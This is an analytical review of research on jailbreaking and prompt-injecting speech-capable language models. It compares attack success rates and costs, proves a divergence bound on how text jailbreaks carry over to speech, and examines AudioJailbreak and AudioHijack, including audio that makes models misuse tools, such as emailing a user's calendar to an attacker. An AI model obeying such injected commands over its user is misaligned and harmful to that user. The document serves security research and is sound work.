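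Scoring cannot be the only cause, because PAP, SSJ and speech editing ranked in the same order on GPT-4o's audio model in both studies. A better test would be to score the same answers with both methods, which would show directly whether any attacks change rank and would not require rerunning the models.

### How long the attacks take

A success rate also doesn't measure how much work an attack needs. Peng and colleagues measured the time to prepare each request and get an answer. For PAP, BoN and AdvWave, they timed the queries up to the first success. Attacks with success rates above 60 per cent usually took at least 100 seconds, while SSJ and AMSE reached around 40 per cent in about 10 seconds.

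The slower attacks can still be practical in the most common setting in this research, where the user is the attacker, although the researchers call them impractical in real-world scenarios. Someone who wants one dangerous answer can easily wait two minutes. The delay matters more to someone who wants thousands of answers or has to attack during a live conversation.

AMSE's 10-second figure appears to cover a single edit, because the researchers did not time AMSE to its first success. Its success rate, however, counts a success with any of 18 edits. ICA's time leaves out about two hours spent producing its examples, which an attacker would need to produce only once.

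The attacks also differ in how many queries they need. AdvWave averaged 4.3 rounds, PAP 12.7 and BoN 57.7. AdvWave sends the fewest queries because it adjusts to each answer, but every round also requires calls to other language models. BoN needs no model to write its variants, but it sends many more recordings to the target. Sending dozens of near-identical harmful requests could attract a provider's attention, and timing figures don't include that risk. Defences can also increase the number of attempts, and the most effective one in JALMBench by this measure more than doubled it.

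Feng and colleagues separate the time an attacker spends preparing recordings from the time spent querying the model. Their table gives the average seconds per request across ten models with no added defence, rounded here to one decimal place.

| Attack | Rewriting | Audio editing | Speech synthesis | Preparation total | Model's answer | Judging | Query total | Overall total | Multiple of plain request |
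|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Conventional jailbreak | 1.0 | – | 5.3 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Role-play | 1.1 | – | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 3.6 |
| Buried request | 1.1 | – | 4.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 11.2 | 3.4 |
| Acoustic variation, 20 tries | – | – | 43.5 | 43.5 | 24.1 | 7.3 | 31.4 | 74.8 | 22.5 |
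| Signal edits, 20 tries | – | 33.2 | 0.3 | 33.5 | 18.0 | 6.9 | 25.0 | 58.5 | 17.6 |

The audio attacks are slow because each makes 20 tries. A single try takes 3.7 seconds with a new voice and 2.9 seconds with a signal edit, about the same as a plain request. One role-play takes as long as three new voices. If the researchers had given role-play as much time as the 20-try voice search, it would have had six tries.

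Dividing the time by the success rate gives the average time per success. Role-play takes 32 seconds per success, acoustic variation 163 and signal edits 262. Plain requests take 47 seconds, less than every attack except role-play, because they are quick to make. This measure suits an attacker who will accept answers to any of the requests. Someone who wants one particular answer may have to run the long search, because moving on to another request won't produce that answer.

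Preparation time matters less when an attacker can make recordings in advance and reuse them against other models. Query time is harder to avoid, and successful attacks add to it because a model takes longer to write a full answer than a refusal. Responses averaged 78 tokens and 2.1 seconds when all ten models refused a request, compared with 276 tokens and 5.4 seconds when all ten answered.

None of these times includes playing a recording aloud, because the researchers gave the models audio files. An attacker using a device's microphone would have to play every attempt in full. Suppose a plain request lasts 6 seconds and a role-play 25. Playing 20 versions of the plain request would take two minutes, and BoN's 600 variants would take an hour, compared with 25 seconds for one role-play. At these lengths, a good script would still be faster when played aloud, provided that the device accepts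 25 seconds of speech.

Feng and colleagues warn that their figures depend on their hardware, software and batch sizes, and that a commercial service could be faster or slower. The ratio between the time for one try and the time for 20 should vary less than the exact number of seconds.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair test would use the same models, requests and judge for both families, as each of these studies does, but it would also give every attack the same access. An audio-only test would exclude SSJ and the staged conversation, while a test that allowed typing would also include typed jailbreaks. The revised *Alignment Curse* comes closest to equal access because it compares attacks separately under each condition.

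Equal budgets are harder to define, because a limit on queries favours methods that put a lot of work into each prompt, such as AutoDAN-Turbo, while a limit on time favours quick edits. Researchers could avoid choosing between them by reporting the success rate after one try, five, 20 and so on, with the time taken at each point. They should count tries made in text or on another model, and say whether the attack could learn from earlier answers. These figures would also show whether extra tries succeed on more requests or keep failing on the same ones.

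The attacks should include the strongest available from each family, chosen before the results are known and tuned with similar effort. A direct test of PAP and BoN would give each 40 tries on the same recent models. Researchers could then combine them by testing plain and persuasive wording in both ordinary and altered voices. The four combinations would show how much the words and the sound each contribute, and whether altering the voice helps when the wording already works.

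Finally, the test needs a control for repetition. Peng and colleagues set each model to always output its most likely next token, so repeating the same recording would give the same answer. A product that adds some randomness to its answers might refuse a plain request nine times and comply on the tenth. Playing the unaltered request as many times as the attack is tried would show how much of the attack's success comes from repetition alone.

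## Theory and measurements inside the models

Persuasive jailbreaks kept most of their effect on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B when a speech synthesiser read them aloud, but lost more than half of it on InteractiveOmni. *The Alignment Curse* attributes such differences to how closely a model's internal states for speech match its states for text. If the match is close enough, the model must treat a spoken jailbreak almost as it treats the written one. The paper proves a version of this claim and tries to measure how close the match is.

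### A measure of how far speech differs from text

The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q over a finite set of outcomes, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i)),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes i. In words, draw an outcome from P, work out how many times likelier it is under P than under Q, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of that logarithm over many draws. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

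Suppose a model has only two possible internal states after a prompt, A and B. Typed prompts lead to each state half the time, while the spoken versions lead to A 60 per cent of the time and to B 40 per cent. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. If the model always complies in state A and always refuses in state B, it complies with 50 per cent of typed prompts and 60 per cent of spoken ones. Even a divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a gap of 10 percentage points in compliance.

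The order of the two distributions matters because KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ. The researchers put speech first because developers train the audio encoder to map sound into the region the language model already uses for text. A small divergence in this direction means spoken prompts seldom produce states that are rare for typed prompts, though typed prompts may still produce some states that spoken prompts never do.

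### Proof of the bound

The paper's main result is that if the divergence between spoken and typed prompts with the same meaning is at most d, the probabilities of an unsafe answer differ by at most √(d/2).

Let z be the model's internal state after a prompt, and f(z) the probability of an unsafe answer from that state. The same layers turn z into an answer whether the prompt was spoken or typed, so f is the same function in both cases. The probability of an unsafe answer to spoken prompts is the average of f over the states those prompts produce, and likewise for typed prompts.

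Since f is always between 0 and 1, these averages are furthest apart if f is 1 for every state that is likelier under speech and 0 for all the others. The gap then equals the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of states. For any other f the gap is no larger, so

|P(unsafe | speech) − P(unsafe | text)| ≤ TV.

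Pinsker's inequality, a general result about probability distributions, says that

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

Since KL is at most d, the gap is at most √(d/2), which proves the result.

*The Alignment Curse* takes Pinsker's inequality as given, but the proof is short. Take the set of states on which speech and text differ most. Let p be the probability that a spoken prompt leads to a state in this set, and q the probability for a typed prompt, so that TV = |p − q|. Sorting all states into two groups, inside and outside the set, discards information, which can't increase the divergence. The divergence between the two groups,

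k(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

is therefore at most KL. It remains to show that k is at least 2(p − q)². Hold p fixed and vary q. The difference k − 2(p − q)² is zero at q = p, and its slope is

(q − p) × (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4).

Because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference falls as q rises towards p and grows after that, so it is never below zero. Hence 2 × TV² ≤ k ≤ KL, which rearranges to Pinsker's inequality.

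The total variation distance would give a tighter bound than the divergence. The researchers use the divergence because it is an average they can estimate from samples, while the total variation distance depends on finding the worst set of states.

If a typed jailbreak succeeds with probability t, the spoken version must succeed with probability at least t − √(d/2), where d is the divergence. The bound restricts the gap between the two probabilities only when d is below 2, because at 2 it already allows a gap of 1. The researchers call a divergence of 2 the "curse line" for this reason.

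### A worked example

The researchers estimated the divergence on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for the three text-transferred attacks. The table lists the estimates beside the mean StrongREJECT scores. The scores for the typed attacks are the same in both versions of the paper, but two of the scores for the spoken attacks changed.

| Attack | Estimated d | Largest gap allowed | Typed score | Spoken score, first version | Spoken score, revised version |
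|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A StrongREJECT score runs from 0 to 1, like a probability. The proof still works if f(z) is the expected score of an answer from state z, provided that z also identifies the request.

PAP's gap was 0.09 in the first version, just under the limit of 0.10, and disappears in the revision. AutoDAN-Turbo's gap fell from 0.25 in the first version to 0.09 in the revision, both below the limit of 0.33. For ReNeLLM, the formula gives a limit of 1.29, which is larger than any possible gap, so the limit doesn't constrain its gap.

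AutoDAN-Turbo could easily stay within these limits, since its spoken score could have been as low as 0.55. The two-group formula from the proof is stricter. Under it, a fall from 0.84 to 0.75 requires a divergence of at least 0.027, slightly more than the 0.02 estimated for PAP. The first version's result for PAP is therefore weaker support for the theory than the simpler bound implies. However, with only 100 requests, chance could easily explain so small an excess, and the revised scores pass the stricter test.

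### How reliable the estimates are

The researchers had to estimate the divergence because the distributions of a model's internal states are unknown. They trained a classifier to tell states produced by speech from states produced by text. If the classifier gives a probability s that a state came from speech, s/(1 − s) estimates how many times more likely that state is under speech than under text. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the speech states gives the estimated divergence.

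A divergence of 0.02 means that the classifier gave typical odds of only 1.02 to 1 that a spoken state came from speech, which is close to guessing. The odds were about 1.25 to 1 for AutoDAN-Turbo and about 28 to 1 for ReNeLLM.

A classifier with thousands of inputs and few examples can find accidental differences, which would inflate the divergence estimate. To reduce this risk, the researchers compressed each state to 15 numbers and scored only states that the classifier had not seen in training. They chose 15 because it gave the estimate closest to zero on samples from two identical distributions, where the true divergence is zero. Nearby settings and other types of classifier gave similar results.

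That check shows that the method doesn't produce large false differences, but it could still miss real ones. Compression can remove a difference between speech and text but can't create one, so the full states may diverge more than the 15 numbers do. The bound would then allow a gap larger than 0.10 for PAP.

The high estimates are also imprecise because the researchers keep the classifier's probabilities away from 0 and 1, which limits how large an estimate can get. All three attacks on InteractiveOmni had estimated divergences between 2.93 and 3.28, close to ReNeLLM's 3.33 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. These four estimates may only mean that the classifier could nearly always tell speech from text, and the true divergences may be much larger and further apart.

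The proof also assumes that z contains everything in the prompt that affects the answer. A language model writes each word of its answer using the internal states at every position in the prompt. The classifier needs an input of the same size for every prompt, so it works from a summary. Two prompts could have nearly the same summary but differ at earlier positions in ways that affect whether the model refuses.

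Finally, d describes a whole set of prompts. A small divergence limits how much the average success rate can change, but some jailbreaks could still stop working when spoken while others start to work.

### When the condition fails

The researchers point out that a small divergence is sufficient for a jailbreak to transfer but not necessary. In the revised paper, ReNeLLM's divergence stays above the curse line, yet its spoken version kept 84 per cent of the typed score on Qwen3-Omni. The researchers credit the model's better understanding of audio. Another possibility is that speech and text differ in ways that have little to do with refusal, such as a trace of the speaker's voice, which the classifier would count as divergence even if it had no effect on the answer.

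The theory also assumes that the spoken and typed prompts have the same meaning, but some text jailbreaks lose their meaning when spoken. The researchers tested two attacks on Qwen3-Omni that disguise a whole request by encoding its characters, one in ASCII codes and the other in Base64, where capital and small letters have different meanings. The mean StrongREJECT score fell from 0.58 when typed to 0.09 when spoken for ASCII codes, and from 0.37 to 0.02 for Base64. Measured by keyword matching, however, the Base64 success rate rose from 44 to 99 per cent, apparently because the model stopped refusing when it could no longer interpret the request.

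### Divergence and transfer across attacks and models

If the theory holds in practice, attacks with a lower divergence should lose less effectiveness when spoken. The revised paper tests this with a transfer score, which is the spoken StrongREJECT score divided by the typed one, so a score of 1 means the jailbreak lost no effectiveness. The last column covers PAP prompts read in five voices, at three speeds and by three synthesisers, varying one of these at a time.

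| Model | PAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | Range for PAP across voices, speeds and synthesisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 1.05–1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.00–1.05 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90–1.01 |
| InteractiveOmni | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30–0.51 |

The choice of voice or synthesiser made very little difference to spoken persuasion on the three Qwen models. It mattered more on InteractiveOmni, where the faster recordings transferred better than the slower ones.

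The researchers then plotted transfer scores against estimated divergence. Across the three attacks, the correlation was −0.96 on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and −0.94 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, where −1 would be a straight line sloping downwards. For PAP, the correlation across the four open models was −0.96.

These correlations are less conclusive than they seem. The points include several recordings of the same attack, which are bound to give similar results, so each plot effectively compares only three attacks or four models. Among the models, the three Qwen models all have low divergence and transfer scores near 1, while InteractiveOmni has high divergence and a transfer score of about 0.4. One outlier like this can produce a correlation close to −1, and InteractiveOmni may differ from the Qwen models in other ways that affect transfer.

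The researchers acknowledge that the plots also had few points with a divergence between 1 and 2. They filled this gap by adding noise to the recordings, and the downward trend continued. Noise makes speech less like text inside the model, but it also makes the words harder to understand. A model that mishears a jailbreak will give a less harmful answer, so these extra points can't show whether poor comprehension or some other mismatch caused the loss.

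The pattern across layers is less open to this objection. On most of the models, divergence is high in the early layers, where the states still reflect whether the input was sound or text, and falls in the middle and later layers. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that the traces of their audio edits faded in the later layers of Qwen2-Audio. Some decline is unavoidable because each layer computes its output from the layer before and can't recover a difference that has disappeared. But on InteractiveOmni, the divergence for PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo never fell below 2, and both attacks transferred poorly there.

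### JALMBench's comparison of architectures

Peng and colleagues studied whether a model that refuses a plain harmful request in text also refuses it in speech, and whether this depends on how the model takes in sound. Three of their models illustrate the range.

| Model | How sound reaches the language model | Typed success rate | Spoken success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous vectors | 9.6% | 58.9% |
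| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous vectors | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete tokens | 18.7% | 19.5% |

The researchers conclude that models which map audio features directly into the embedding space also need safety training on audio. They suggest that models with discrete audio tokens may inherit more of the text model's refusals, because audio and text tokens lie closer together in the embedding space.

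Qwen2-Audio is evidence against explaining the loss of refusals in speech by architecture alone. It uses continuous vectors, as LLaMA-Omni does, but complied with only one more of 246 requests when they were spoken than when they were written, whereas LLaMA-Omni lost refusals in speech. The two models also have different language models and different training, either of which could explain the difference.

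The case for discrete tokens is even weaker. GLM-4-Voice's text and spoken rates differ by only two requests in this comparison, but the gap would be nearly eight percentage points using the paper's other figure for the spoken rate. Even if the model's refusals carried over completely from text to speech, its text refusals were poor. It answered more than twice as many spoken harmful requests as Qwen2-Audio.

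The mathematical bound also works in reverse. If the success rates differ by g, the divergence must be at least 2g². LLaMA-Omni's gap of 49.3 points therefore implies that its states for typed and spoken requests diverge by at least 0.49, which can be calculated without a classifier. But a small gap doesn't imply a small divergence. A model could answer the same number of typed and spoken requests while representing them quite differently, so the similar rates on GLM-4-Voice and Qwen2-Audio don't show that either model represents speech and text similarly.

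Peng and colleagues' evidence about closeness comes from t-SNE plots, which map points from a space with thousands of dimensions onto two dimensions. t-SNE is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours, but it does not preserve larger distances. Clusters far apart on the map may differ only slightly in the original space, and clusters that overlap on the map may be easy to separate along a dimension the map has lost. The map can also change with the settings or the random starting position.

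Even an accurate map would show only how similar speech and text are overall. For safety, it matters whether they differ in the features that lead to a refusal, which may be a tiny part of the model's internal state. A model could place spoken and typed requests in clearly separate clusters and refuse both, or place them together and refuse only one.

*The Alignment Curse* also uses t-SNE, to plot each prompt's final-layer state at the last token. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, spoken and typed PAP prompts overlap, as do spoken and typed AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, but spoken and typed ReNeLLM prompts form separate clusters. The classifier's estimates agree with the plot, so the paper's argument does not depend on the plot alone.

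### Why a close match carries over both refusals and weaknesses

Peng and colleagues treat closeness between speech and text as a way for models to keep their refusals, while *The Alignment Curse* warns that it lets jailbreaks through. The same inequality supports both papers' seemingly opposite advice to developers, because it limits the gap in either direction.

Suppose that a model answers 5 per cent of plain harmful requests and 85 per cent of persuasive ones when they are typed, and that the divergence is 0.02 for each set of prompts. When the requests are spoken, the model must then answer at most 15 per cent of the plain ones and at least 75 per cent of the persuasive ones, so both the refusals and the way around them largely carry over from text to speech.

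When speech and text are far apart, the theory allows the success rate to rise or fall, and the tested models showed both. On LLaMA-Omni, a plain request was much more likely to succeed when spoken, because refusals learned from text did not carry over. On InteractiveOmni, a persuasive jailbreak was much less likely to succeed when spoken, but SSJ and the staged conversation still worked well, so the protection was not general.

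Aligning speech more closely with text would therefore probably lower the success rate of plain spoken harmful requests on a model like LLaMA-Omni, but only to the rate for typed ones. It would do little against spoken persuasion, because typed persuasion already succeeded on most requests in JALMBench. A model with perfectly matched speech and text would on average be as easy to persuade aloud as in writing.

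The revised paper's subtitle, *Modality Alignment Supercharges Audio Attacks via Text Transfer*, overstates the effect. Closer alignment makes a spoken jailbreak work as well as the typed one. This gives nothing to attackers who can type, but it helps those with audio-only access, whose spoken jailbreak would otherwise be a less faithful copy of the typed one.

The researchers also describe a fundamental tension between capability and safety. It exists in current models because understanding speech well requires close alignment between speech and text, which also lets text jailbreaks work when spoken. But the tension depends on those jailbreaks working in text. If developers made a text model that resisted persuasion, closer alignment would carry that resistance over to speech. The bound does not extend to attacks that alter the sound, because they are designed to push the model's state away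 from the one the typed request would produce.

### What a model hears in an optimised sound

Attacks on the sound itself have to be studied differently, because the altered recording has no typed equivalent to compare it with. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) examined how a model interprets sounds that an attacker has optimised using the model's gradients. Such sounds are mostly meaningless noise to a person.

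The researchers worked with SALMONN-7B, which is convenient for this purpose because it analyses each recording with two encoders. One comes from the Whisper speech recogniser and picks up spoken words. The other, BEATs, identifies sounds in general and can attach labels such as "snicker" or "drip". Throughout the optimisation, the researchers recorded the five most likely BEATs labels and the words Whisper transcribed to follow how the interpretation of the audio changed.

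The optimised sounds encoded first-person toxic speech that listeners could not perceive. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the perturbations most effective at eliciting toxic answers work by embedding features of language in the signal. If so, the encoder receives something like a sentence where a person hears noise, and the attack resembles a text jailbreak more than its audio origin suggests.

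The same perturbations also worked with different requests and starting recordings, so they can't contain the wording of each request. The hidden speech may instead set a hateful tone that the language model continues, as it would continue a hateful text.

The choice of target output could have produced this result. The researchers optimised the sounds to make the model generate derogatory sentences, and derogatory speech is a natural prompt for those. AdvWave's white-box version optimises for an answer that begins by agreeing to help, so its perturbations may contain something different, or nothing recognisable as language. SALMONN-7B is also easy to jailbreak. Its language model, Vicuna, learned its refusals by imitating ChatGPT's answers and has no additional safety filter. A model with stronger refusals might require another kind of perturbation.

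Whisper's transcripts are also indirect evidence. SALMONN feeds its language model features from Whisper's encoder, not transcripts, and speech recognisers sometimes produce words from sounds that contain none. A transcript shows how a speech recogniser decodes the features, which may differ from how they affect the language model.

To test whether the words explain the attack, researchers could record the transcript in an ordinary voice and play it to the model with the same requests. If this recording worked about as well as the optimised sound, the words would probably explain the attack, and a typed version should work on the same model too. If it failed, the perturbation must depend on something that the transcript leaves out.

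## Transfer to other models and to products in use

An attacker who wants to jailbreak someone's voice assistant may have to prepare the attack on a different model and then play it through a loudspeaker. A jailbreak that still works on one model after being converted to speech may fail on another, and room echoes may disrupt a recording that works as an uploaded file.

### Text jailbreaks prepared on a surrogate

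The first version of *The Alignment Curse* includes an experiment in which the attacker can speak to the target model but can't type to it. The researchers used Qwen3-Omni as the surrogate model and collected more than 70 jailbreak prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on it. They converted these prompts to synthetic speech and played them to four other models. For comparison, they applied two audio-only attacks directly to each target: speech editing and Shen and colleagues' VoiceJailbreak, which uses short stories. The table gives mean StrongREJECT scores.

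| Spoken attack | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | InteractiveOmni | GPT-4o-audio | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP, from surrogate | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, from surrogate | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ReNeLLM, from surrogate | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| VoiceJailbreak, direct | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Speech editing, direct | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

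The comparison favours the text jailbreaks, because the researchers carried over only prompts that had already worked on the surrogate, while the scores for the other two attacks cover all 100 requests, including the hard ones. This selection probably explains why PAP and ReNeLLM scored higher here than their averages of 0.67 and 0.38 when the researchers prepared them for the same four targets and counted every prompt.

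A rough but harsh correction assumes that each method had a qualifying prompt for only 70 of the 100 requests, and that the other 30 would have scored zero on every target. The means would then fall to 0.50 for PAP, 0.41 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 0.34 for ReNeLLM, all still above VoiceJailbreak's 0.27. The advantage would no longer hold on every model, however, because PAP would fall to 0.28 on InteractiveOmni, below VoiceJailbreak's 0.36.

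The researchers also typed the same prompts to the targets, which helps separate the effectiveness lost in moving between models from that lost in speech. On InteractiveOmni, the typed prompts scored between 0.74 and 0.82, so they had transferred well from the surrogate and lost their effect only when spoken. On GPT-4o-audio, AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts lost effectiveness in the transfer instead. When typed, they scored 0.75 if prepared for that model but 0.42 if carried over from the surrogate, and speaking the transferred prompts caused no further drop.

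AutoDAN-Turbo revises its prompts in response to a model's answers, so it may fit them to that model. PAP's arguments seem to work on language models more generally. PAP prompts transferred from the surrogate model scored 0.88 on GPT-4o-audio when typed and 0.81 when spoken.

The two audio-only attacks in the surrogate experiment were weak comparisons. The experiment left out BoN, which also needs only sound and did far better than speech editing on GPT-4o-Audio in JALMBench. The result shows that a text jailbreak prepared elsewhere can be useful to someone with audio-only access, but not that it would beat a long search over sound. That search would send the target up to 600 recordings per request, while a prepared prompt takes one.

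### Why optimised sound is harder to carry over

A white-box audio attack relies on the gradients of one model, called the surrogate. Suppose the attacker changes each of the n numbers in a waveform by a small amount e, always in the direction that makes the desired answer more likely on the surrogate. If a unit change in any number has the same effect, c, and the effects add up, the total effect on the surrogate is n × e × c.

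A second model may respond to the same change in the opposite direction. If the two models agree on the direction for a share a of the numbers, and c is the same for both, the effect on the second model is

n × e × c × (2a − 1).

If all the numbers agree, the perturbation works equally well on both models. If 60 per cent agree, it has a fifth of its original effect on the second model, and if half agree, it has none. Real models are more complicated, but this calculation shows how a perturbation can work well on one model and fail on another, even if both process ordinary speech accurately.

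Several differences between models can make optimised audio changes less likely to transfer. The models' encoders may divide the sound into different time steps and keep different features. Models with discrete audio tokens each have their own codebook, so a change that alters a token on one model may not alter any on another. The language model also matters, because the attacker has optimised the audio to produce a particular final answer, not just a particular encoder output. Spoken persuasion avoids most of these problems because developers train every speech encoder to preserve the words.

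Earlier attacks on speech recognisers had the same difficulty. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) noted in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* that attacks which hide commands in noise often depended heavily on white-box knowledge of a specific model. Kang and colleagues reported the clearest transfer failure for speech-capable language models, in which recordings optimised on SpeechGPT did poorly against GPT-4o.

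### AudioJailbreak and attacks by a third party

Chen, Song and colleagues found that long text jailbreaks worked badly when spoken to early end-to-end models. They then designed an optimised attack, AudioJailbreak, and computed its sounds on open models with continuous encoders. They tested two kinds of attacker. One is the user, who controls the whole prompt and wants a harmful answer. The other is a third party, who can only add a sound after the user has finished speaking, without knowing in advance what the user will say.

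The third party needs a sound that works after many different requests and does not alarm the user. Chen, Song and colleagues therefore optimised each sound over several ordinary requests and tried disguising the sounds, for example as music or background noise. They suggest that such an attack could target a smart speaker at home, a meeting-room assistant or a public information kiosk.

On the models used to compute the sounds, the user's attack succeeded at least 46 per cent of the time, and the third party's attack nearly always succeeded when the researchers optimised the sound for a specific request. A single sound meant to work after any request succeeded at least 76 per cent of the time.

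In the main tests, the third party's aim was denial of service, and an attack succeeded if the model's reply began with the chosen words, a rude refusal to help. Models learn to refuse during safety training, so making them refuse an ordinary question is a different task from making them answer a harmful one. The figures above therefore do not mean that a third party can extract harmful content more easily than a user can.

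The same caution applies to GPT-4o-Audio, which Chen, Song and colleagues attacked with sounds computed on other models. The model resisted when the attacker controlled the whole prompt and wanted harmful content. When the sound followed a user's words, the attack succeeded between 13 and 34 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the model is vulnerable to third parties, and their results support this for denial of service. But the two tests differed in the attacker's aim as well as in how much of the prompt the attacker controlled, so they do not show that adding a sound at the end is a better way to jailbreak the model.

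It is also unclear how much of this transfer came from the perturbation. Some versions of the added sound contain a spoken instruction to ignore the user. That instruction could affect GPT-4o-Audio even if the optimised part of the sound had no effect.

### From a file to a room

When a loudspeaker plays a recording, the microphone picks up the direct sound along with reflections from the walls and furniture. If x(t) is the recording at sample t, the microphone receives

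y(t) = Σ r(k) × x(t − k) + noise,

where r(k) is the strength of the sound that arrives k samples late and the sum runs over all the delays. The values r(k) together are called the room impulse response. In a room with a single echo at half strength, each number in the received waveform is one sample of the recording plus half of an earlier one.

A mild echo that leaves speech intelligible can still disrupt a perturbation, because the attacker chose the perturbation's value at each audio sample and the echo mixes those values together. The echo also changes with the room and with the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, so the attacker cannot compute one correction that works everywhere.

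Chen, Song and colleagues found that earlier optimised attacks became much less successful when played over the air. They optimised AudioJailbreak to work on average across a range of room responses. Its success rate over the air was 88 per cent for the attacker who controls the whole prompt and 70 per cent for the third party, though the 70 per cent again concerns denial of service.

The researchers report playback and transfer to GPT-4o-Audio as separate results. An attack on a closed product through its microphone would usually have to survive both. If the two losses were independent, a 70 per cent success rate in playback would reduce a transfer rate of 13 to 34 per cent to between 9 and 24 per cent. The true figure could well be lower, because a sound that barely works on an unfamiliar model is more easily defeated by echo.

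Text jailbreaks should lose less effectiveness than audio-originated ones when played aloud in a room, if the microphone picks up the words. Shen and colleagues' story-based jailbreaks usually worked when played from a laptop to a phone, with no adjustment for the room. They did not also upload the recordings as files, so nobody knows how much playback lowered the success rate. Their close-range test was also much easier than reaching a smart speaker across a kitchen.

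### AudioHijack and injected commands

A third party can also tamper with a recording that the user later gives to an assistant, such as a podcast to summarise or a meeting to transcribe. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes one such attack, AudioHijack. The attacker can alter the recording but has no access to the user's typed or spoken instructions.

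This is prompt injection rather than jailbreaking in the usual sense, in which the person asking obtains a prohibited answer. An injected command makes the model act for someone other than its user, and the action may be ordinary, such as sending an email, which is harmless if the user wants it sent. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, so it may not help against a command that looks harmless but comes from the wrong person.

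Chen, Wang and colleagues made models misbehave in six ways: claiming that a recording was empty, refusing ordinary requests, giving false information, passing on a suspicious link, adopting a different persona, and misusing a tool. Refusing ordinary requests is almost the opposite of a jailbreak, so the reported success rates measure control over the model's behaviour and should not be ranked with those of PAP or BoN.

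The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, in *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją*, reported success rates of 79 to 96 per cent on 13 open models. The research paper's abstract gives the same range, but both the lowest and highest rates come from tests of tool misuse on only three models. For the other five kinds of misbehaviour, which the researchers tested on all 13 models, average success rates were between 84 and 94 per cent.

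SpeechGPT was the exception, with success rates between 15 and 42 per cent. The researchers attribute this to its vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves an attacker few ways to alter the input. Two other token-based models, with more than 16,300 audio tokens each, lacked this protection.

The tool tests required more than a suitable reply. The model had to call the tool, write the call in valid syntax and supply the right details. Chen, Wang and colleagues define success as the product of the shares that passed each stage. For an attack that made Voxtral Mini look up a user's calendar and email it to the attacker, this was

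0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.59.

The same attack succeeded 83 per cent of the time on Phi-4-multimodal and 95 per cent on Ultravox. It succeeded less often on Voxtral Mini, mainly because that model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

A third party's recording must also work whatever the user asks. On Voxtral Mini, recordings optimised for a single request succeeded only 18 to 65 per cent of the time with other requests. Optimising over many requests raised the success rate above 77 per cent for every kind of misbehaviour. The researchers traced the difference partly to attention, which determines how much weight a language model gives to each part of its input. In failed attacks, the model gave more weight to the user's words than to the altered sound.

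Long recordings weaken the attack for a similar reason. On Gemma-3n, the smallest model, a short altered passage of fixed length succeeded 97 per cent of the time in a one-minute clip and 58 per cent in a ten-minute clip. Altering a longer passage recovered much of the loss, so length alone would not make an hour-long podcast safe.

AudioHijack disguises its changes to a recording as ordinary reverberation, which people can hear. Press accounts overstate how hidden the sound is. Futurism, a technology news site, described it as completely undetectable to the human ear, and Rzeczpospolita wrote of frequencies that people cannot hear. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the disguise with signal-quality scores and used no human listeners. They compared each altered recording with a version of the original that already had reverberation added, so the scores do not show whether a listener would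 notice the difference from the clean original.

Futurism also imagined a YouTube video that takes over a smart speaker nearby. The paper's experiments fed recordings directly to the models and did not test devices. AudioJailbreak's playback results make the idea plausible, but they come from a different attack with a different aim.

### The Microsoft and Mistral tests

Chen, Wang and colleagues then sent recordings to three models that Microsoft and Mistral run as commercial services. They prepared the recordings on local copies of Phi-4-multimodal and Voxtral Mini, and kept 50 successful trials for each kind of misbehaviour. The table shows how often those recordings still worked on the commercial services.

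| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the audio is empty | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses ordinary requests | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a suspicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |
| Mean | 75% | 72% | 45% |

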